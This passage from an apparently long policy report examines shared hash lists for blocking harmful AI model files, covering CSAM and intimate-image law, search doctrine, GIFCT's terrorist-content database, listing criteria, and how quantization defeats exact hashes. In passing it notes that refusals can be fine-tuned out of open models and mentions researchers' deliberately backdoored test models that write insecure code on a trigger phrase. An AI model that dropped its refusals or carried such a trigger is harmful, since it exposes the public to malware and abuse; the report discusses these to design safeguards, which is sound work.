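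Section 2258C lets NCMEC give providers hashes from these reports, but not the images themselves. Providers do not have to use the hashes.

The reporting duty probably does not extend to models. It covers apparent violations of certain federal criminal laws, and those on abuse images require a "visual depiction". The definition of that term includes stored data that can be converted into an image, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers weights. But the wording fits a compressed photograph much better than a set of weights, which can produce countless pictures and usually stores no particular one. A hub does have to report sample pictures or training images posted with a model if it learns of them and they appear to be CSAM.

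British rules put more pressure on companies to look for illegal material. Since 7 April 2026, providers have had to report the child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, according to Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a November announcement, describes new measures extending hash matching for CSAM to pornography sites, and hash matching for terrorist material to other platforms. The US Congress has a good constitutional reason not to require such searches.

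### Private and government searches

The Fourth Amendment protects people in the US against unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private company that searches its own service. If the company finds something and hands it over to the police, the private search doctrine generally allows them to repeat the company's search without a warrant, but they usually need one to go further.

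*United States v. Ackerman*, a 2016 federal appeals court decision, shows how a hash match can lead to a legal dispute. AOL's filter matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email and all four pictures to NCMEC, where an analyst opened everything. The court held that NCMEC was a government body, or at least acted as an agent of the government, because Congress had given it special duties and powers. It also held that the analyst had gone beyond AOL's search, since AOL had not opened the email or looked at the other three pictures. Ackerman's conviction ultimately stood because NCMEC had relied in good faith on the law at the time.

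Courts still disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a picture that matches a hash list. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and *United States v. Miller* (2020), appeals courts allowed police to open a matching file without one, because they already knew from the match almost exactly what they would see. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court required a warrant when nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's own files.

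The reasoning in *Reddick* and *Miller* would fit an exact match between two weight files, since an examiner who has studied the listed file already knows every byte of a matching upload. The reasoning would be much weaker for a lineage fingerprint match, because related models may do different things.

A company can also become an agent of the government without receiving an order. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that it wanted the tests and claimed a right to the results.

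A model list maintained at a government's request could face the same objection. The safest arrangement is for an agency to supply evidence about a model, a private organisation to decide whether to list it, and each hub to decide whether to check uploads. Courts have generally treated providers that scan for their own business reasons as private actors, even though the law requires them to report what they find.

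The doctrine matters most for files in private repositories, because someone who publishes a model openly can hardly claim that opening the file invades their privacy. Even for private files, the usual remedy for an unlawful search is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, and there may be no trial if possessing the model is not a crime.

### Intimate images and consent

An intimate picture of an adult can be legal or illegal to share depending on whether the person in it consented. An assessor can't tell this from the picture. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, therefore lets the person in the picture create the list entry:

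1. The person selects the picture on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device computes a hash. The picture never leaves the device.
3. StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies.
4. A company that finds a match checks the picture against its own rules and removes it if it breaks them.

This protects people who don't want a stranger to see the picture, but it also means nobody verifies an entry before companies receive it. Someone could submit a harmless photograph because they want it taken down. Companies have to catch such entries when they review matches, whereas NCMEC's analysts do most of that checking before they list anything.

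The US Take It Down Act of 2025 also focuses on the person depicted. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of an identifiable adult without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, subject to conditions and exceptions. Since May 2026, it has required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The request must state that the person depicted believes in good faith that they did not consent.

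Platforms have a strong reason to remove images first, because they are not liable for removing a lawful image in good faith but can face action from the Federal Trade Commission for leaving an unlawful one up. The Act does not require them to let the uploader contest the claim, so false requests are a real risk.

The UK's Crime and Policing Act similarly sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images and makes people who fail to comply personally liable under criminal law, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets out its May 2026 decision to recommend that certain providers use hash matching for these images. Ofcom has since started an enforcement programme to check what companies are doing.

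Nobody can tell from a model file alone whether it was stolen, or whether the woman whose face an adapter reproduces consented to its use. A list could accept claims from the model's owner or the woman herself, but it would then need StopNCII's safeguard, which is a review by the hub before removal becomes final. It would probably also need a way for the uploader to reply.

### The British offences for image generators

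The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April 2026, contains an unusually clear legal ground for listing a model. Section 72 creates an offence involving a "CSA image-generator", which is anything made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. The definition expressly covers programs, services and "information in electronic form". A weight file fits that description, and so does a LoRA adapter, because it helps to create the images.

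Section 99 of the same Act creates a separate offence for generators of intimate images, such as "nudification" tools that produce a fake nude picture from an ordinary photograph.

| | CSAM generators | Intimate-image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Making, adapting or supplying one | offence | offence |
| Possessing one | offence | not covered |
| Test | somebody made or adapted it for this use | a reasonable person would think so from the circumstances |
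| Main defence | no knowledge and no reason to suspect | took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | not in force in late August 2026 | in force since 29 June 2026 |

The CSAM offence applies only if somebody made or adapted the model to produce CSAM. The ability to produce it is not enough. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the Act, the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers whose models others misuse. This scope is close to Thorn's category 2c. The offence would not cover Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it would cover a version that somebody fine-tuned on abuse images.

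An entry based on this offence therefore needs evidence of purpose, which is sometimes easy to find. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a dark web forum that offered 202 models in December 2025, including some that reproduced the faces of known victims. A file's metadata sometimes contains the captions or file names of its training images, although the maker can remove them. Purpose would be harder to prove for a model trained on adult pornography that also produces CSAM very readily, because its behaviour alone might not show that anyone adapted it for that use.

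The law applies to each file separately, which helps with altered copies. A quantized version of an illegal generator is still made for the same purpose. The status of a descendant that can no longer generate the same material is less certain, so an assessor should examine it before treating it as illegal.

Part 5 of the Act contains matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Scottish offence covers only photographs and images that look like photographs, so it would not cover a model made for drawings. This boundary may be hard to apply. In Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the criminal lawyer Daniel Jackson warns that AI images increasingly fall between the clearly artificial and the highly photorealistic. As of 25 August 2026, the government had not set a starting date for any of the three offences. Until they take effect, a British list can use the definition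 but cannot describe its entries as models that are illegal to possess under these offences.

The CSAM and intimate-image offences both protect a host that stores a user's file, if the host did not know what the file was when the user provided it and promptly removes it or disables access on finding out. A match with a carefully checked list would be strong evidence that the host now knows. If the match comes during the upload, the host should refuse the file, because it can no longer claim that it received the file without knowing what it was. If a new list entry produces a match later, the host must act promptly.

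A hub that never checks its files may keep this protection because it does not know what they contain, so the offences alone give it little reason to adopt a list. Once a hub has a match, however, the offences make it easy to decide to block the file.

The organisation that keeps the list may need to possess illegal models to audit entries or compute new hashes. The CSAM offence includes a defence for acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the person charged has to prove it. Another part of the Act lets the government authorise suitable organisations to hold such models for testing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates. Testing also needs permission because a successful test creates an illegal image. Anyone setting up a list in Britain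 should get this authorisation before collecting files.

### Other legal grounds for an entry

EU law may soon offer two more grounds, because an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems for generating CSAM and non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026. However, the Act distinguishes systems from models. According to its preamble, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, so the ban probably doesn't cover a weight file on its own. It is more likely to apply when a hub also lets visitors run the model on its website, or when somebody uploads the weights as part of a working app.

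The other possible legal ground is a revised EU directive on child sexual abuse, which would cover the model files themselves. The IWF describes a proposal to criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering models designed to produce CSAM. The EU's institutions were still negotiating the directive in March 2026. If they adopt it, member states would have to write the offence into their own law.

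Ordinary criminal law may already apply to some people who publish models. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) worked through scenarios under German law with the help of two cybercrime prosecutors. They concluded that a developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative could be liable for assisting a user who generates CSAM. The outcome depends mainly on intent, but also on facts such as the model's purpose and the quality of its content moderation. Criminal liability is therefore too uncertain a basis for a list entry, since two people could publish the same weights and only one of them might have committed an offence.

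In March 2026, the IWF found no US federal law that explicitly criminalised CSAM generators. Federal law does cover production of AI-generated CSAM, under child abuse image laws if it shows a real child and under obscenity laws if it does not. Since January 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. "Sole intent" is a demanding test, and as in the EU, it is open to argument whether "system" covers bare weights.

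For other dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, US law offers even less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not prohibit publishing weights or identify any model that a hub should refuse.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain advanced models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule. The rule exempted models with openly published weights, so it might have supported an entry for a stolen closed model, but not for a model that its developer chose to release. A list operator who wants to rely on export law should check for newer controls and how they treat published files.

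The owner of a stolen or leaked model may also have a claim under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets owners sue a person who discloses a trade secret knowing that someone obtained it improperly. The claim weakens once copies have spread, because the weights may no longer be secret. It may also fail against a hub, because Section 230 generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property law, but Congress specified that the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count as such a law.

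Copyright offers a quicker procedure. The owner sends the hub a takedown notice, and the hub removes the file to keep its protection from damages. If the uploader disputes the notice, the hub normally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues. Meta used such a notice in 2023 to get GitHub to remove a tool for downloading the leaked weights of its LLaMA language model. It remains unclear whether weights qualify for copyright in the US, because US law requires a human author and an automated training process produces the weights.

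Trade-secret and copyright claims concern ownership, so a company can use them against a leaked model even if it is harmless, but nobody can use them against a dangerous model that its owner gives away. A shared list should label entries based on these claims separately or leave them out, so that hubs don't mistake a commercial dispute for a safety finding.

### Removing a lawful model

A hub can prohibit legal models in its terms of use, which uploaders accept when they open an account. The terms should describe the prohibited category in advance and be specific, because a rule against "harmful models" leaves more room for dispute than a rule against models fine-tuned to help with cyberattacks.

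In the US, Section 230 also shields the hub from liability when it voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. Another clause covers anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied this second clause to a security company whose software blocked another firm's programs, so the clause could plausibly protect the organisation that runs a hash list.

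The same court limited this protection in *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), when it refused to protect a security company that had allegedly blocked a competitor's software in order to harm it. The limit matters for a list run by AI companies because a developer that sells access to its own model could profit from listing a rival's free model. When a member company proposes a competitor's model, independent assessors should therefore make the decision and record their evidence.

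Government involvement raises a free-speech problem as well as the one about searches. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban a book, but its letters mentioned possible prosecution, and police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done in response. The Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it restated the principle that officials may persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech.

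A government blocklist of lawful models would look uncomfortably similar if officials hinted at penalties for hubs that ignored it. Courts have not settled whether weights count as speech, and a sensible plan should work whichever way they rule. Some courts have protected computer source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas, but people can't read weights in the same way. An agency can give its evidence to the list operator and leave both the operator and the hubs free to reject it.

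The EU allows voluntary removal too, but the Digital Services Act makes hubs explain themselves. When a hub removes a file because it is illegal or breaks the terms of use, it must normally give the uploader a statement of reasons. For a match with a hash list, this would include:

- what the hub removed or restricted, and for how long if the measure is temporary;
- the facts behind the decision, and whether software detected the file or made the decision;
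- the law or the term of use that the file breaks, and why;
- how the uploader can contest the decision.

Larger hubs must also offer a free internal appeal for at least six months, and they can't decide appeals entirely by software. A hub has to apply its terms objectively and proportionately, with regard to users' rights.

A list that contains only hashes would leave a hub unable to meet these duties, because the hub could tell an uploader that the file matched an entry but not why the entry exists. For each lawful model on the list, the operator needs to give the hub a short reason that it can pass on to the uploader, without including instructions for misusing the model. The operator also needs to provide a contact who can review the evidence if the uploader appeals.

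## Deciding which lawful models to list

A hub can refuse legal models under its terms of use, but it has no legal standard for choosing which ones. Social networks have a similar problem with terrorist material, because a video illegal in one country may be legal in another. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), whose members share hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content. Its database is the closest precedent for a shared list of lawful models, because the companies had to agree on what to include without a common legal definition.

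### From a UN list to GIFCT's own criteria

At first, GIFCT members could share hashes only of images and videos from groups on a UN Security Council sanctions list. GIFCT has said the scope was this narrow because sharing hashes was sensitive and it needed a definition that everyone accepted. Using the UN list also meant that the companies didn't have to argue over which groups were terrorist, since the UN had already decided.

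The list had large gaps. For example, the Christchurch attacker belonged to no group on it. In 2019, GIFCT began accepting attackers' footage of their own violence. Culliford (2021) reported for Reuters in July that the database still consisted largely of material from Islamist groups such as Islamic State and al-Qaeda. GIFCT was about to add attackers' manifestos, as well as documents and links from other groups, including the Proud Boys, a US far-right group. GIFCT (2021) had asked academics and other specialists how to widen the criteria.

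The result is GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), which gives three ways for a hash to qualify:

- A group on the UN list produced the content.
- An attacker or accomplice created it, and the attack led GIFCT to activate its incident response process at a level that allows hash sharing.
- The content passes four behavioural tests. Its producer is not a government body, it carries a recognisable mark such as a logo or slogan, hatred of a protected group is central to the producer's ideology, and the content itself advocates violence.

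Content must pass all four behavioural tests to enter the database, so an unbranded video that praises an attack would not qualify, however unpleasant it is. This limits the database to cases members are likely to agree on, but it also means the database misses a lot.

The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, warns that shared lists tend to spread from one purpose to others with a weaker justification. GIFCT's repeated expansions could be an example. But the narrower list was biased too. It covered Islamist violence much better than far-right violence, and GIFCT gives this as one reason for expanding. A model list based on an existing government list would likewise reflect that government's priorities.

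### What members share

A GIFCT member that finds terrorist content hashes it, checks that it meets the criteria and adds the hash to the database with labels. When another member finds a match, it decides what to do under its own rules. GIFCT doesn't tell members to remove anything.

According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report*, the database had about 2.4 million hashes at the end of 2025. They represented about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT names 23 of its 39 members as using the database or connecting to it. Anthropic and GitHub joined GIFCT in 2025 but are not among the 23.

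The report gives about 123,500 both as the number of hashes members added in 2025 and as the growth in the total. Both can be true only if members removed almost no hashes. The number of distinct items hardly changed from the roughly 408,000 that GIFCT counted a year earlier. Either most of the new hashes were for other versions of known items, or members removed about as many items as they added.

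Different versions of the same material take up much of the database. It has 119,764 hashes for material from a single killing in Udaipur, India, and 90,772 for the Christchurch attack. GIFCT attributes such numbers to people who keep sharing new versions to evade detection. A list of models would have the same problem, so the operator should record one decision for each model and attach all of the model's hashes to it. Otherwise, correcting a mistake would mean finding thousands of separate entries.

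Labels tell members why a hash is in the database. About 92% of hashes have a label for the type of behaviour:

| Behavioural label | Share of labelled hashes |
|---|---|
| Glorification of terrorist acts | 75.6% |
| Graphic violence from an attack | 16.0% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.3% |
| Imminent, credible threats | 2.1% |

Most of the database therefore depends on a judgement about glorification, which can be a crime in Britain but is usually lawful in the US. The labels let a platform with strict rules block all of this material while another blocks only threats and instructions. Hubs also have different rules, so a model list could serve more of them if each entry included the type of harm and the kind of evidence behind it.

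### Errors and oversight

Early criticism of GIFCT focused on secrecy. In *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, the Counter Extremism Project complained that companies had explained little about how they used the hashes. GIFCT now publishes the figures above, which describe the contents of the database, but outsiders can't use them to work out how many posts members remove because of it. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can look up the entries.

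Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* also points out that removed material may be impossible to recover, even if it is valuable as a record or evidence. A news programme may show part of an attacker's video, and a human rights group may keep a copy to document a crime. A hash can't distinguish these uses from propaganda, so a person has to look at the context, and small platforms often lack the staff for this. The Network expects wrongful removals to most affect groups that are already marginalised or under surveillance, such as Muslims and speakers of minority languages.

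The database's design also lets one company's error spread. GIFCT does not store the original pictures and videos, so it can't check a hash against the original content. Other members see the content only when someone uploads a match. Reviewing the match stops the error from spreading further, but if members remove matches automatically, one moderator's mistake can take an innocent video off several platforms at once.

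Members can report whether they agree with an entry, but only about 2% of hashes (roughly 48,000) had any feedback at the end of 2025. Most of the feedback was positive, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because members choose which hashes to comment on. NCMEC's auditors, by contrast, checked more than half a million files. GIFCT (2022) did report on a first exercise to sample hashes and review their quality.

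In 2024 GIFCT asked the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland, to lead a review of the database. START held sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organisations. Its recommendations aimed to make the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT says the review led it to look at what stops members from giving feedback.

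GIFCT (2025) promised to implement the recommendations during 2025, but the visible results have been modest. The share of hashes with feedback was about 2% both before and after that year, and GIFCT's latest annual report still refers readers to the criteria from December 2022. GIFCT planned to set up another group in 2026 to discuss how to refine the database.

Nobody outside the companies can make them act faster. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) describes a committee with 10 members from civil society, two from international organisations and eight from governments. GIFCT and its board can ignore the committee's advice as long as they give reasons. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube made up the board at the time, and GIFCT's members have since elected Discord and Twitch to join them.

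A model list should copy GIFCT's labels and its members' freedom to decide, but it shouldn't let a company add an entry alone. GIFCT has to accept hashes quickly because footage of an attack spreads within hours and members handle hundreds of thousands of items. A model list would probably have hundreds or thousands of entries, few enough for a second organisation to examine each model before it is listed. GIFCT's members sometimes delete a hash because they no longer have the content behind it, so the operator of a model list should keep a copy of each listed file where the law allows.

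### Built for harm or merely capable of it

Tech Against Terrorism's *understanding hash list sizes* contrasts terrorist content with other online harms, where people who keep lists can build on decades of established law and investment. People listing dangerous models have even less to build on, because there is no UN list to borrow and the same capabilities can be useful or harmful depending on the user.

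Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce CSAM, but people also use it to make ordinary pictures. Listing it would affect all of these users, and listing its descendants that can also produce CSAM would add a huge number of harmless models. A version fine-tuned on abuse images is a much better candidate because its purpose is harmful.

Purpose can be hard to determine, though. Invoke told Thorn that it could not distinguish models built to "nudify" people in photographs from models that were merely capable of it. This is understandable, because Invoke receives files that users have found elsewhere, and evidence of a model's purpose may not come with the file. That evidence may be on the page where the maker first published the model, in an advertisement or in a forum post. If a list's operator saves the evidence when it adds an entry, a company like Invoke can rely on the entry instead of guessing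 the purpose from the weights.

### Three possible rules

A list could use any of three rules to decide whether a lawful model belongs on it.

Under a **purpose rule**, the operator lists a model if somebody built or adapted it for a specific harmful use. Assessors look at how the maker describes the model, what data they used and how they advertise it. This takes little computing power and keeps general-purpose models off the list. But a maker can avoid the rule by not describing the model, or by labelling it "for research only".

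Under an **ability rule**, assessors test a model on a set of dangerous tasks and list it if its score reaches a fixed threshold, regardless of what its maker says. But the score depends on the testers' effort and the tools they give the model. Ordinary models will also find the threshold easier to reach as they improve, so after a year or two the list might have to include most new general models.

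An **added-ability rule** compares the model with what people can already download. If *s* is the model's score and *b* is the highest score of any unlisted model on the hubs, the operator lists the model when *s* − *b* is at least a set margin. This is the most logical of the rules, because blocking a model achieves little if people can easily download an equally good one. It is also the hardest to apply, because assessors have to test several models in the same way and repeat the comparison whenever a better one appears.

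Both of the rules based on ability depend on how testers treat refusals. Many general models refuse harmful requests, but people can remove this behaviour from an open model by fine-tuning it. Here are invented scores for three new models and the best one already on the hubs:

```
                                   as published   refusals removed
model tuned to write malware            38%             40%
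general model, strong cyber skills      15%             65%
safety researcher's test model           5%              5%
best model already on hubs              12%             50%
```

Suppose the threshold is 45% and the margin is 10 points. If testers use the models as published, the ability rule lists none of them. The added-ability rule lists the malware model, which is 26 points ahead of the best existing one.

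If testers first remove the refusals, the results reverse. The malware model is 10 points behind the best existing model, so the added-ability rule no longer lists it. That rule does list the general model, which is 15 points ahead. The ability rule also lists the general model, but it would require hubs to take down the best model they already have as well.

Both ways of testing are valid. Scores for a model as published show what a casual user can get from it, while scores with its refusals removed show what a more determined person can get. An operator has to decide which of these people the list is meant to hinder before it can choose a sensible threshold.

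| | Purpose rule | Ability rule | Added-ability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model tuned for malware | list, if evidence of purpose exists | list only if the model is highly skilled | depends on how testers treat refusals |
| General open model with strong cyber skills | don't list | list | list until similar models appear |
| Safety researcher's test model | may list by mistake | usually don't list | usually don't list |

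Safety researchers sometimes deliberately train a test model to misbehave, for example to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and then check whether their methods can detect the problem. A careless assessor could read the description and conclude that someone built the model to cause harm. The relevant purpose is what the maker wants other people to do with the model, which here is to improve detection.

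However, a research purpose can't justify exempting every file. If a researcher publishes a model that writes effective malware, criminals can use it as easily as one from a criminal forum. Many test models have weak or artificial abilities, and hubs can leave these up. For the few that work well enough to be dangerous, the researcher could share the weights with other researchers on request.

### Draft criteria

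The purpose rule is the best starting point for a shared list. It would produce the fewest disputes between hubs, much as the UN list did for GIFCT's members, and it fits the distinction British law makes for CSAM generators. It needs some protection against false evidence. Someone could upload a rival's harmless model under a new name, describe it as a malware generator and report it. Because the copy has the same hash as the original, listing it would block both.

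An operator could require the following for each entry:

1. The harm is on a short, published list, such as writing malware or making sexual images of real people without their consent.
2. At least two independent pieces of evidence show that somebody built or adapted the model for this harm. An advertisement and a sample of the training data would count, but two posts by the same anonymous user would not.
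3. A test confirms that the model does what the evidence suggests. It only has to work, and need not be better than other models.
4. The assessors have looked for an earlier upload of the same file with an innocent purpose.
5. A second organisation, with no commercial interest in the result, agrees with the decision.
6. The entry states which copies and descendants it covers, what kind of evidence supports it and when someone will next review it.

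These criteria would cover the model tuned for malware if its maker left enough evidence. They would exclude the general model, the harmless test model and Stable Diffusion 1.5. A nudifying model would qualify if its maker advertised it for that purpose, but not if it was simply good at drawing nudes.

The criteria would miss some dangerous files. If a maker uploads a malware model without a description, assessors have little evidence to judge it by, and makers will have more reason to omit descriptions once they know how the list works. The general model may also be the most dangerous of the three examples, since it is the most capable once somebody removes its refusals. But many people use such a model to find and fix security flaws, and thousands may have downloaded it before any assessor could finish testing it. The developer has to decide before publishing the weights whether the model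 is safe to release.

A general model could justify an exception if its developer had kept it closed and its weights were then stolen or leaked. Such a model may be far more capable than anything people can download, and it has few legitimate users outside the developer's own service. The added-ability rule works reasonably well here because the developer has probably tested the model already. An operator could therefore accept the model on evidence of ability alone and label it as accepted on that basis.

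### Who can supply the evidence

Hubs are the best source of evidence about a model's purpose because they have the model's page, its earlier versions, the uploader's other models and complaints from users. They should save this material before they delete a page, because an assessor at another organisation can't examine it afterwards. Security companies and child protection groups can add what they find on criminal forums, where makers may be more open about what a model is for.

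Evidence of what a model can do is harder to get. Developers can test their own models most thoroughly and have the best test results when one leaks, but an operator shouldn't rely on them to judge competitors' models. Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have relevant expertise and can share their results, but should leave the listing decision to others. University groups and independent testing organisations could check a claim when its source has an interest in the outcome.

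Full tests may be expensive, so the operator should first check whether a proposed entry meets the other criteria. A test of cyber skills is unnecessary if there is no evidence of purpose and nobody claims the model leaked. Assessors also need to record which version of the file they tested, what tools they gave it and whether they removed its refusals. Without these details, a hub that gets a complaint can't tell whether a different test result means the entry was wrong.

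### How long an entry stays useful

Entries based on added ability go out of date when an unlisted model catches up. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) four to seven months behind the most advanced models in cyber skills. This gives a rough idea of how long it would be worth blocking a leaked model from the frontier. Consider an invented example:

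```
1 January   a developer launches a closed model with record cyber skills
1 March     someone leaks the weights
1 April     assessors finish their work and list the model
1 May       open models catch up, if the lag is four months
1 August    open models catch up, if the lag is seven months
```

The entry would be useful for one to four months. If the assessors finished in a week instead of a month, the shorter period would grow from 30 days to 54. If the leak happened eight months after launch, open models would probably have caught up, and there would be little reason to list the model for its cyber skills.

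The estimate is only a guide because it compares the leading models of each kind, and a particular leaked model may be unusually good at one task and stay ahead for longer. It also covers only cyber skills, so it doesn't measure how quickly open models catch up in other areas, such as biology. For a model that was open from the start, the relevant gap is the time until the next comparable open release, which could be much shorter because several developers publish strong models.

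Entries based on a model's purpose stay useful longer. A model that makes sexual images of a particular woman can harm her just as much after better image generators appear. A malware model will become less appealing once people can tune a newer, stronger one, but some people may still prefer a file that is ready to use. Keeping the old entry takes almost no resources and inconveniences few legitimate users.

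An out-of-date entry for a general model does more damage, because hubs would be blocking a file that is no more dangerous than the ones they allow. The operator could review entries for general models every three months and let them expire after six months unless a new test shows that the model is still more dangerous than those the hubs allow.

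## Recording a listed file: exact hashes and what breaks them

Once assessors have approved an entry, the operator has to record the model in a form that hubs can check. The simplest record is the SHA-256 hash of each weight file. It catches only unchanged copies, but these are common. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,182,818 of the 5,688,779 model files counted on Hugging Face, about 21%, duplicated another file. A third of the repositories had at least one duplicate, often because a user had uploaded someone else's model without changing it.

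The figure for weights alone may be lower. The duplicates took up only 8.2% of the storage, so they were smaller than average. Repositories also share settings files and tokenizers (files that tell a program how to split text into pieces for the model).

Files that appear in more than one model can cause false matches even when the hash function works perfectly. Suppose someone makes a dangerous model by fine-tuning only the later layers of an ordinary one, and publishes it as four files. The first file may be identical to the ordinary model's first file, so listing its hash would block both models. Before listing a hash, the operator should check whether the base model or other public models contain the same file, and leave the hash out if they do.

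The list also needs to store each file's full hash. Programs often shorten hashes for display. In a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the developer AUTOMATIC added a field for the full SHA-256 hash next to an existing "short hash". If a list kept only 8 of the 64 hexadecimal digits, there would be about 4.3 billion possible hashes. The 4.5 million distinct files in the count above form about 10 trillion pairs, so roughly 2,400 pairs would share a shortened hash by chance.

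### What ordinary operations change

The table shows what each common operation on a weight file does to a full model.

| Operation | Bytes | Weights | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the file | same | same | same |
| Editing the metadata | different | same | same |
| Splitting the file into parts | different files | same | same |
| Converting the format at the same precision | different | same values, perhaps in another order | practically the same |
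| Changing the precision, for example from 32 to 16 bits | different | slightly rounded | almost the same |
| Quantizing to 8 or 4 bits | different | rounded more heavily | usually similar |
| Merging an adapter into its base model | different | different wherever the adapter applies | same as using the two together, apart from rounding |
| Fine-tuning | different | some or all different, usually slightly | slightly or very different |

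Renaming a file leaves its SHA-256 hash intact. Editing its metadata, splitting it or converting it to another format changes that hash but not the weights, so a hash computed from the weights alone can still match. Rounding the weights or training the model further changes the weights themselves, which makes the model much harder to recognize.

Adapters are a particular problem because merging a small, listed LoRA adapter produces a full-size model that doesn't contain the adapter's arrays, only their effect on the base model's weights. The operator can do the merge itself and record the result, but users can also merge an adapter at a reduced strength, and each strength gives different weights. Adapters are also common, making up 388 of the 1,742 repositories that Wang and colleagues sampled for their tests.

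### How quantization changes the numbers

In its simplest form, quantization divides each weight *w* by a scale *s* and rounds the result to a whole number *q*. To use the model, a program multiplies *q* by *s* again. Here are four weights with a scale of 0.1:

```
original weight     0.12   -0.33    0.70    0.04
divided by 0.1      1.2    -3.3     7.0     0.4
stored integer      1      -3       7       0
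read back           0.1    -0.3     0.7     0.0
```

Three of the four weights have changed, and the new file's hash is unrelated to the old one. The model still works because each weight contributes only a little to its calculations. For example, if the model multiplies these weights by the inputs 2, 1, 3 and 1 and adds the results, the original weights give 2.05 and the rounded ones give 2.00.

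A hub can't reverse quantization to recover the listed file. Every weight between 0.05 and 0.15 becomes the integer 1, so the hub can't tell from the integer that the original was 0.12. Two quantized copies of one model may not match each other either, because they can use different scales. With a scale of 0.05, the same four weights become 2, −7, 14 and 1.

Real formats use many scales. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the formats of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its Q4_0 format divides the weights into blocks of 32. Each block has its own scale and stores its weights as 4-bit integers from −8 to 7. Other formats add an offset to each block or arrange the blocks in groups of 256 weights with further scales.

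### What quantization costs in performance

Kurt quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, in 13 formats and tested each version on mathematics, common sense, following instructions, general knowledge and truthfulness. These are five of the results, including the original:

| Version | Reduction in size | Average score | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | none | 69.5 | 77.6 |
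| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 47% | 69.4 | 77.5 |
| Q5_0 (5-bit) | 65% | 69.9 | 79.1 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 69% | 69.2 | 77.4 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 77% | 65.5 | 68.3 |

The 5-bit version scored slightly above the original, though Kurt warns this may be noise. The 4-bit version lost about 0.3 points on average, although it was less than a third of the original size. The smallest 3-bit version lost 4 points on average and more than 9 in mathematics.

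The damage can be severe below 3 bits. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports that a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion weights, had a perplexity of 11.0 at 16 bits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. GPTQ, a common quantization method, raised it to 12.0 at about 4 bits, 15.2 at about 3 bits and 357.7 at about 2 bits. Another method in the same test, HPTQ, kept it to 22.6 at about 2 bits, so the damage also depends on the method.

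This limit does little to help a hash list, because an 8-bit copy already has a different hash and performs almost exactly like the original. Unlike cropping, which spoils a picture, quantizing makes a model cheaper to run, so people have a good reason to do it even if they have never heard of the list. Neither test specifically measured harmful skills, but there is no obvious reason moderate quantization would remove them while leaving mathematics and general knowledge intact.

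### How many versions a model can have

Popular models have far too many versions for anyone to examine individually. In August 2026 Hugging Face reported that its hub had 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 82,506 derived from Google's models, according to Constellation Research. Users added about 180–210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

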